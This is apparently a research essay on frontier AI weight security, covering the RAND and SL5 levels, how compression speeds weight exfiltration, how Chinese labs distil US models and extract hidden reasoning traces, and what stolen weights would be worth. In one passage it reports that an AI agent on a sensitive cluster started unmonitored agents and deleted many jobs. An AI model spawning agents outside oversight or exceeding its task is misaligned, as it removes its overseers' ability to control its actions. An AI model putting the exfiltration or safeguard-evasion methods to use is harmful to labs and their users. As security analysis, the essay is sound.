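Anthropic also depends on other companies' security, because it runs its models on rented chips. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online post about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, argues that weights are at most as secure as the cloud providers that host them, and concludes that Anthropic is probably breaking its promise to resist corporate spies at those providers. An Anthropic employee disagreed, saying the company was well protected even against partners' staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but a security rating for the lab alone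 is incomplete. The risk report lists the uneven security of compute providers among the reasons protecting weights is getting harder.

Most other large developers have published promises about weight security too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found the subject in 11 companies' policies, but the promises differ a great deal:

- Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, matches security to what a model can do. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it.
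- xAI's framework of August 2025 promises enough security to stop a motivated attacker that is not a state. It makes no such promise about states.
- Meta's framework of February 2025 names no RAND level. It restricts access to dangerous models and promises protection against hacking, but for the most dangerous ones only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

None of these documents commits a company to SL5. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy recommends SL4 for the industry, at least one level above what the *Financial Times* reported for Anthropic.

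### How size protects the weights

An intruder who reaches the weights still has to get them out. RAND focused on weights partly because they are so large. Nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers the way an engineer can memorise a model's design, and a transfer that big is easier to notice or block. A lab can slow the transfer by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights.

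Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes. Transferring them would take about 44 hours over a connection limited to 100 megabits per second, and about 18 days over one limited to 10. A gigabyte of code and documents would take about 13 minutes at the lower speed, so such limits do much less to protect algorithmic secrets.

The tighter limit is less drastic than it sounds, because text takes up little data. Ten pages of answers a day for each of a million users comes to about 30 gigabytes, which averages less than 3 megabits per second. But a company that also sells images, voice, video or the output of coding agents needs far more capacity, and an intruder could try to use that capacity. RAND recognised that a commercial model is hard to isolate because it has to be available online.

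An attacker can weaken this protection by compressing the weights before sending them out. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who is already inside the server and is willing to spend effort later restoring a damaged copy. They shrank a small open-weight model (1.5 billion weights) about 16-fold. After restoration, its accuracy on a standard knowledge test had fallen by only 1.6%. If the same ratio held for the 2-terabyte model, the 18 days would fall to about 28 hours and the 44 hours to less than three. Brown and colleagues conclude that a theft that once took months might take only days.

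That conclusion is less certain for frontier models. The paper suggests that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold, but this estimate is based on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, not on a restored model that works. Companies also often run their models already compressed two- or fourfold, so compressing them further would save less. If the 2 terabytes were already at half size, 16-fold compression in total would mean the thief could shrink them only eightfold more, and the transfer through the tighter limit would take a little over two days.

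Each extra day a transfer takes gives the defender another chance to notice it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability *p* of detection each day, so the chance of finishing a transfer of *T* days unnoticed is (1 − *p*)^*T*. With an invented *p* of 5%, an intruder who needs 18.5 days succeeds 39% of the time, while one who needs 28 hours succeeds 94% of the time. These figures overstate the attacker's chances because they leave out the weeks or months it takes to reach the weights, when the lab could also discover the break-in.

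### What SL5 would require

A non-profit task force has begun to work out how a lab could withstand the strongest attackers on RAND's scale. It drew on security staff from several labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), mainly covers the measures that take years to prepare.

The draft calls for an air gap, meaning the network where a lab develops its models has no connection to any outside network. Inside that network, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", which run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on outbound bandwidth should prevent theft of the weights even if the other defences fail. Larger transfers between sites have to go on encrypted disks.

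The buildings would follow American government rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. They would have no windows unless safety codes required them, no wireless devices, and shielding against the faint radio signals that computers give off. Only the most thoroughly vetted employees could enter without an escort, and even they could not enter alone. Under the draft, chips would also have to protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the computer around them. Current AI chips fall short of this, and manufacturers need years to change a design.

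The task force wants labs, by 2028 or 2029, to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. But the draft questions whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably detect whether a sophisticated attacker has tampered with training data.

An air-gapped model also cannot answer customers over the internet. The draft is mainly for a lab close to automating AI research, whose best model would earn more by doing research inside the company than by serving the public. SL5 would therefore protect a secret model much better than one on sale. If the lab later released the model, it would have to copy the weights to less isolated machines, where hackers would have a better chance of reaching them.

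### What security costs in research speed

The draft gives no overall figure for how much SL5 would slow research, but several of its rules would clearly cause delay. Engineers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Each enclave must be in a single building, so a lab that trains one model across several data centres might have to stop or find a very different method. Vetting would leave fewer people a lab could hire for its most sensitive work. To limit the slowdown, the draft would let AI models run quick experiments in confined areas outside the enclaves, where code does not need full human review.

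Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives a better idea of what stronger security requires, although its measures fell well short of SL5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company began a general effort to harden its security in April because it was becoming a more attractive target faster than its defences improved. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

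That was not enough by the company's own standards. Its chief executive announced further steps on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security. The company also built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That total does not show how many of the issues a hacker could have used to reach the weights.

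The delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if progress was too slow, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of the American lead. Security accounts for only part of the delay, because Anthropic is also using the time to make its models behave more reliably. Smaller research projects are continuing in the meantime. But a theft could shrink the lead by more than the delay does, if the thief could use the stolen model effectively.

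### Why a vulnerable lab might not be robbed

The Chinese state could afford to steal model weights. An operation large enough to defeat SL3 might cost up to $10 million on RAND's scale, while a leading model costs hundreds of millions to develop. In May 2024, RAND listed basic protections for weights, such as keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access, and found that none was in wide use. China has therefore had years to exploit weak security at a low cost. It may have stolen weights secretly, tried and failed, or decided that other targets were a better use of its hackers.

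If the attackers were caught, the lab would close the hole, and other companies would learn to recognise the attackers' tools, including any that exploit unknown flaws Chinese agencies were saving for other targets. Washington might respond with sanctions or tighter limits on chips. But China has kept hacking despite repeated exposure of its campaigns, so embarrassment alone probably does not deter it.

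Exposure would deter a Chinese company more than a Chinese spy agency. Brown and colleagues found that the most promising defence they tested was a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that lets the owner prove where a copy came from. The watermark does not prevent theft, but a company that sold or published a stolen model would risk being exposed by it. A spy agency could avoid that risk by running the model only on its own machines.

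A spy service with access to a lab's network might also have reasons not to steal the weights. A large transfer could reveal the intrusion and end it, while an intruder who stayed hidden could keep reading about new training methods as researchers developed them. The stolen model would also be out of date within months. In that case China would gain a great deal without stealing a frontier model, and a lab that watched only for large transfers would miss the break-in.

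The incentive to steal weights also depends on the alternatives. Covert access and distillation are cheaper than breaking into a data centre, and they give a Chinese lab some of what it wants. Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as AI companies close those routes with stricter customer checks and other defences, according to ai.rud.is. Blocking distillation could therefore increase the risk of theft unless labs protect the weights better at the same time.

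An insider could avoid the bandwidth limit by carrying the weights out on a disk, which is why the compression paper leaves out attackers with physical access. But few employees need to copy the weights. RAND points out that a lab can let most of them run the model through an interface, without being able to read the whole file. Anthropic also requires two people to approve access to the weights, so a spy would need an accomplice or a way around the rule. Linwei Ding needed no such approval to copy documents at Google.

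A state can bribe or threaten someone who already has access, place an agent in a job, or use an employee to help hackers past the outer defences. RAND expects an SL3 lab to stop ordinary insiders, but Anthropic explicitly says its current protections do not cover sophisticated ones. The US government could help with background checks and intelligence about foreign recruiters, and Rosen wants it to share more of its classified threat assessments with the labs.

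Two incidents in Anthropic's risk report suggest that the chance of detection may be lower than a lab would like. In one, the company learned of April's unauthorised access to Mythos Preview from an outside tip, after the model had been exposed for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the other, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that Anthropic was not monitoring, and the company found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. A spy who only copied files would have left no such damage. When Anthropic published the report in August, its after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all activity on sensitive clusters.

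## How do Chinese labs copy US models through distillation?

A lab needs only a model's answers to distil it, so it doesn't have to break into a network or steal terabytes of weights. American companies and agencies have published a lot of evidence that Chinese labs distilled US models on a huge scale in 2025 and 2026, but very little about how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

### From prompts to a trained student

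"Distillation" used to have a narrower meaning. In Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues' 2015 method, the student model learns the probability that the teacher model gives to every possible output, according to the RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*. Companies that sell access to a model usually return only the finished text, so today's distillers work from text alone. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" is a better name for what they collect.

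The distiller first picks a skill, such as writing software, and prepares thousands of prompts that exercise it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude, the company's family of models, that it is an expert data analyst and asks for insights backed by complete reasoning. One such request looks innocent, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

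The distiller records the answers and, if it can, the reasoning traces. Because traces are so useful for training, American companies hide them or show customers only a summary, and distillers try to make the model reveal them. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Another lab tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the minority that worked, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

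Raw answers contain mistakes and repetitions, so the distiller filters them, sometimes using the stronger model. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, passed captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it. Anthropic counted 770,609 such exchanges in ten days.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning. Given a prompt, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual token more probable. After enough examples, the student answers similar questions much as the teacher would.

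Finally, the student practises through reinforcement learning. It attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A simple program can check a sum. But *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that it takes a very capable model to judge whether a student has moved a whole codebase into another programming language and kept every feature working. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi all used Claude as a grader of this kind.

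### What the student learns

A researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other models, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that labs mostly use distilled answers to get a student model started, and that the big improvements come afterwards from reinforcement learning. CNAS considers the two stages hard to separate, because a student that starts out better can solve harder problems and learn from them.

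Some invented numbers show how both could be right. Suppose a student model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and gets 64 attempts. It has about a 6% chance (1 − 0.999^64) of succeeding at least once and so having a success to learn from. If imitating a teacher first raises its success rate to 5%, that chance rises to about 96% (1 − 0.95^64). A modest amount of distilled data can therefore make a lot of later practice worthwhile, but the lab still has to run that practice on its own chips.

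The student also has to be capable already. DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to teach several smaller models, according to its paper on R1, a model it released in January 2025. On a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, a student model with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9% and one with 32 billion scored 72.6%, against 79.8% for R1. A 32-billion-weight model trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher scored only 47%. These gains are large, but DeepSeek was distilling its own model and had every reasoning trace. A lab that covertly gathers partial traces for a student already close to the teacher should expect smaller gains.

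Broad factual knowledge is hard to copy through distillation because nobody can ask the teacher about everything, so the student must get most of it from its own pre-training. The teacher's safeguards mostly don't transfer either, because a student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training includes refusals, and a distiller has little reason to collect them. Reasoning seems to transfer more broadly. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distilled reasoning could help a model with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects.

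### How the labs get access

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese labs mostly get access through resellers. The resellers run thousands of accounts under false identities, pay for some of them with stolen credit cards, and use access keys stolen from legitimate customers. When a provider closes one account, the reseller switches to another. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

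Much of this trade happens openly. CNAS found that the biggest seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had completed more than 50,000 transactions, and that one relay service listed the cost of bans as an ordinary operating expense. Many of the buyers are not involved in distillation, including university professors, students, software developers and hobbyists, according to Lawfare.

A lab can also collect Claude's answers to other people's questions. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors that had logged other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to harvest its customers' exchanges. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved at least part of the results. In ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests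 from people who thought they were using its Kimi model.

### The accusations

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek pulling large amounts of data from OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. In a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said DeepSeek's employees had written code to collect its models' outputs automatically and had disguised where their requests came from. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, but did not say who was behind it.

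Anthropic followed on 23 February with its report of 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

The White House adopted the charge on 23 April in NSTM-4, a memo from Michael Kratsios to federal agencies. The memo named no companies (Defense One, 2026). In it, the White House promised to share information with American labs, help them coordinate, develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). A House committee had just approved H.R. 8283, a bill that would authorise sanctions. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

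In June, Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global. Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers than its February post and covered four more labs.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
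| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Named, no count |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| SenseTime | Not named | Named, no count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times February's total. Better detection may explain some of the increase. The February post also omits the period its counts cover, so readers cannot calculate a growth rate from the two columns.

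Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, and Anthropic says the results helped train three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and research new model designs. This ordinary engineering help, obtained without permission, could be valuable even if Alibaba never trained a model on Claude's answers.

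In a joint advisory on 8 September, the three security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists specific allegations, including that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model and that Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

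### How good is the evidence?

Resellers hide their customers, so connecting an account to a lab takes some work. In February Anthropic said it made these connections using internet addresses, the technical information attached to each request, and payment details. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and compared the timing with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms.

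Those are sensible methods, and Anthropic expressed high confidence in the results. But outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because Anthropic has not published the account records and request logs. Anthropic also competes with the labs it accuses, and in its February post it used the findings to argue for chip export controls. These interests are a better reason to doubt its policy conclusions than its basic finding, because falsely accusing a named company would be risky.

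The exchange counts are less certain than the finding that the campaigns happened. Some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an analyst could easily attribute one lab's traffic to another. The total also mixes different activities, so an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it already had, and some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's came from customers who wanted an answer.

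The government's advisory is only partly independent of the companies' reports. It repeats Anthropic's account of MiniMax's 24-hour switch, published more than six months earlier. The agencies may have checked such claims against intelligence, but they have not publicly explained how.

Two details in the advisory are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. According to SecureWorld's summary, DeepSeek's campaign fed the training of V3 and R1 and targeted Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, among others. But DeepSeek released the original V3 and R1 in December 2024 and January 2025, before any of those three American models came out, so they could have helped train only later versions. The older GPT-4 variants on the list are better candidates for the source of the original V3 and R1, the models that made DeepSeek famous.

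The claim about Fable 5 is also a problem, because Anthropic reported that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable. That was an attempt by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic says the requests that Moonshot relayed went overwhelmingly to the Opus models. The agencies may know about traffic that Anthropic could not see, since Anthropic may have little or no view of what customers ask when they use Claude through a cloud company.

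Evidence from China supports the general charge. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* draws on published Chinese papers about copying the reasoning of American models, and some of those papers discuss how to avoid detection. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and cites an interview in which a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation is widespread. This evidence and the separate complaints from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make it very likely that several leading Chinese labs covertly distilled American models, though they do not confirm any particular number.

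### Did the Chinese government take part?

The agencies inferred that Beijing was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld points out that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop describes the practice as something China's leaders tacitly encourage but do not direct. Anthropic's narrower accusation in February blamed three labs and traced some accounts to individual staff, but did not allege state coordination.

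CNAS calls the three campaigns "possibly coordinated" because different companies used similar methods. A simpler explanation is that the labs bought access from the same resellers, a practice Anthropic later found to be common.

The forwarded requests are also evidence that the Chinese government did not direct these campaigns. Moonshot sent Anthropic surveillance footage from a user whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese military, as well as internal code and working passwords from major Chinese companies. DeepSeek forwarded material from engineers building a police case-management system. If the government had been in charge, it would very likely have stopped the labs from sending such secrets to an American company.

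It is much easier to believe that Chinese officials knew about the trade. Resellers advertise on popular Chinese shopping sites, so officials could have found them with a search. A congressional committee also found that major operators route traffic over the networks of two state-owned telephone companies. Officials may not have known, however, what each lab did with the models' answers.

### How much did it help?

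The best public estimate is of how much data the labs took, which is easier to measure than how much it helped them. Lambert estimates that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contain 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS cites both figures and concludes that, even divided among the three labs, the data taken was far larger than R1's entire fine-tuning set.

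MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the three labs' exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained roughly 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than it had used to fine-tune R1. The February disclosure was therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek depended on Claude. The September disclosure was stronger evidence because it covered 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks. If those exchanges were as long as the earlier ones, they would contain 110 billion to 300 billion tokens, though not all of them became training data.

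The advisory calls DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, all 6.4 billion tokens of R1's fine-tuning data would have cost $64,000, about 1% of that figure. The much larger body of text used to train V3 may have included more model outputs. DeepSeek's main saving would be the research and computing that American labs paid for to build a model that could write such answers.

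Nobody outside the labs can measure the improvement directly. That would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. An experimenter would need the lab's starting model and private data, and CNAS puts the cost of the training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not isolate the effect of distillation either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that science and programming are easier to distil, or equally that Chinese companies concentrate on skills that customers pay for.

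In Anthropic's own experiments, training a student model on fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected produced "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and work with software tools. Anthropic knows its models best and can run tests that outsiders cannot. But its report gives no scores and does not describe the student model, so readers cannot tell whether the gain would matter to a lab as strong as Alibaba's.

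In NSTM-4, the White House admitted that copies fall short of the originals but warned that they appear comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, was more dismissive in September, saying that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us", according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

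Lebovic (2026) argues in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that a distilled model is not always worse than the original. He says it was until a few months before the memo, but cites the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. A distilled model can surpass the original if the lab keeps training it on problems whose answers a program can check. In that case the advantage came from the lab's own training, which makes it harder to treat distillation as the main explanation for Chinese success.

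CNAS infers from the labs' behaviour that distillation benefits them greatly. It argues that these are skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market, and that running such campaigns for nothing would be "a remarkable strategic error". This is a good argument that distillation is worthwhile, but weak evidence that the benefit is large. The Zyphra researcher suspects that Chinese labs prefer distilled data to hiring human experts because it costs vastly less and gives much of the same quality. A company would make that choice even if the alternative were only somewhat slower and more expensive.

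Sources disagree about how well Chinese labs would cope without access to US models. CNAS takes the small size of China's industry for expert-written training data as a sign that Chinese labs depend on distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues instead that this industry is easy to enter and would grow to meet demand. It predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent labs and milder for big technology companies with their own data. The Zyphra researcher agrees that China has plenty of experts who could write training examples.

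Chinese labs can also use open-weight models as teachers. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert notes how strong the best of these models have become and expects developers to keep learning from them. This reduces the need for Claude or GPT. It also makes blame harder to assign, because a model may have learned from an American one indirectly, through an open-weight model. If one Chinese lab distils an American model and releases the result openly, all the others can learn from it too.

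Chinese labs that credit their progress to their own engineering may still depend on American ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that labs with the most chips have made many of the most notable advances, including reasoning models, and that there is no reason to expect labs with fewer chips to innovate much faster. A Chinese lab could keep up partly by reproducing American discoveries, whether or not it also trained on American models' answers.

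The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development therefore goes beyond the public evidence. Just Security, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that the record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular lab. It is more defensible to say that distillation saves Chinese labs money and time in post-training, and that smaller companies benefit most. Labs still have to build a strong model first and find the chips to improve it.

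### Theft and double standards

Anthropic's September report strengthens the case for calling some of this theft. Sokhansanj doubted that a trade-secret claim would succeed, but he had seen no evidence that distillers obtained complete hidden reasoning traces. Anthropic now reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek got around its protections and recovered traces it had withheld. If a court accepted that evidence, the claim would concern information that Anthropic had tried to keep secret.

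Taking the credit cards and access keys was theft, whether or not distillation is illegal, though the thief may have been a reseller rather than the lab. A Chinese specialist told Caixin Global that American companies have lobbied instead of suing because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

Beijing rejects the accusation. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, and none of the six companies answered the outlet's questions. DeepSeek's researchers had partly addressed the issue in *Nature* in 2025, writing that they had not deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

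The fullest official reply is the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), issued on 27 July after American officials accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5. The ministry said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. It argued that distillation could not explain why Chinese models appear so soon after American ones, or why some are already among the best in the world.

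The short interval is weaker evidence than the ministry suggests, because a lab can collect answers from a new American model within hours of its release and use them in the last stages of training a model it has been building for months. The ministry is more convincing when it credits Chinese research, since distillation cannot replace pre-training or engineers. But its denial that there is any evidence does not address the accounts that Anthropic traced to named labs.

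The ministry's charge of a double standard has some basis. The American lab Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot had released K2.5's weights for others to use, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts.

American labs have also been accused of taking training data without permission. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading about 500,000 books from pirate libraries. When Anthropic complained about distillation five months later, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

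Just Security answers that the Chinese labs used fraudulent accounts to get around explicit restrictions, and that the US government has a security interest that does not depend on whether its companies behaved well. The first point is only partly convincing, because downloading pirated books also ignored the copyright owners' wishes. The second is sound if the copied abilities help China's military or intelligence services, but the size of the theft doesn't show whether they do. The cases also differ in practice, because the books' authors could sue Anthropic in an American court and get paid, while Anthropic would struggle to enforce a judgment against a lab in China.

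## How much would stolen weights help China?

Stealing the weights of a typical frontier model would put China some months ahead of its own labs, and that lead would shrink as the labs caught up. A small, secret operation would gain a lot from the theft because it needs few chips, while the wider Chinese economy would gain much less. If the stolen model could automate AI research, its value to China might instead grow for months after the theft.

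China's gain from stolen weights is what the stolen model adds beyond the best model China could otherwise build, buy or download over the same period. Any estimate therefore has to start with the gap between American and Chinese models.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most common answer is seven months, the estimated time by which Chinese models trail American ones. Epoch AI measures this gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at about 6.5 months, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on its study. David Sacks said it was six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

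The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the US frontier. CAISI estimates each model's capability from the problems it solves, accounting for their difficulty, and reports it on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12 times better. On a problem that DeepSeek's model solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed nearly six times in ten.

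CAISI points out that DeepSeek's own test results suggest a gap of only about two months. But the company's technical paper conceded a gap of three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78% on an unpublished CAISI test of moving software from one programming language to another, but they scored 97% and 100% on one set of competition mathematics.

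*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests. Open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, and the test's questions can leak into training data. A thief wants the model for new work, so the private tests are the better guide.

Some analysts see almost no gap between US and Chinese models. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), and Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% in October, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The October figure compares DeepSeek's score of 81.1 with Anthropic's 83.4 on one set of tests, LiveBench. When leading models already answer most questions correctly, a better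 model has little room to score higher. A month later, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, 28% below Claude Fable 5.2's 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A percentage gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

The newest comparison is AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each major open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 at its release. By 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind because no better open-weight model had come out since.

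The gap therefore also depends on when it is measured. If a new open-weight leader came out every four months, each two months behind at launch, the gap would grow to six months just before the next release and average four. Epoch AI has also measured an average gap of four months between the best open-weight and closed models since January 2026.

Recent news points to a wider gap. Tom's Hardware reports that it could grow to nine months because Chinese labs are losing access to rented chips elsewhere in Asia and American companies have improved their defences against distillation. *The Epoch Brief* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November, five points above the previous record and above the earlier trend (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). However, one model is weak evidence of a new trend.

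The gap also depends on the task. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Moonshot's newest model with the best American ones on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. In October, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A spy agency that wanted a model for one job would care about the gap on that job, which can be much larger than the average gap.

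All of these comparisons leave out models that nobody outside a lab can test. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. About two months passed between the limited release of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5, so a thief who copied Mythos Preview's weights in April would have gained at least two months on top of the gap between public models.

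China may have unreleased models too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it would be arrogant to assume otherwise. But Chinese labs have fewer chips for training models they don't sell, so American labs probably have more of them. A reasonable working estimate of the US lead is seven months for released models, plus two or three more for a model stolen before its release.

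### How quickly a stolen model goes stale

According to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and DeepSeek's V3 matched it that December. Someone who had stolen GPT-4o on its first day would have had about seven months before anyone could download an equivalent. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after only 64 days.

Suppose a stolen model is *L* months ahead of China's best on the day of the theft, and Chinese labs keep improving at a steady pace. The advantage shrinks to *L* − 1 months after one month, *L* − 2 after two, and nothing after *L*. Added up over the whole period, it comes to *L*²/2, so doubling the lead quadruples the total advantage.

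The total gain grows with the square of the lead, so small changes in timing have large effects. If the thief takes two months to break in and get the model working, a seven-month lead falls to five months and the gain falls by about half. If the thief copies the model two months before its release, the lead rises to nine months and the gain rises by about 65%.

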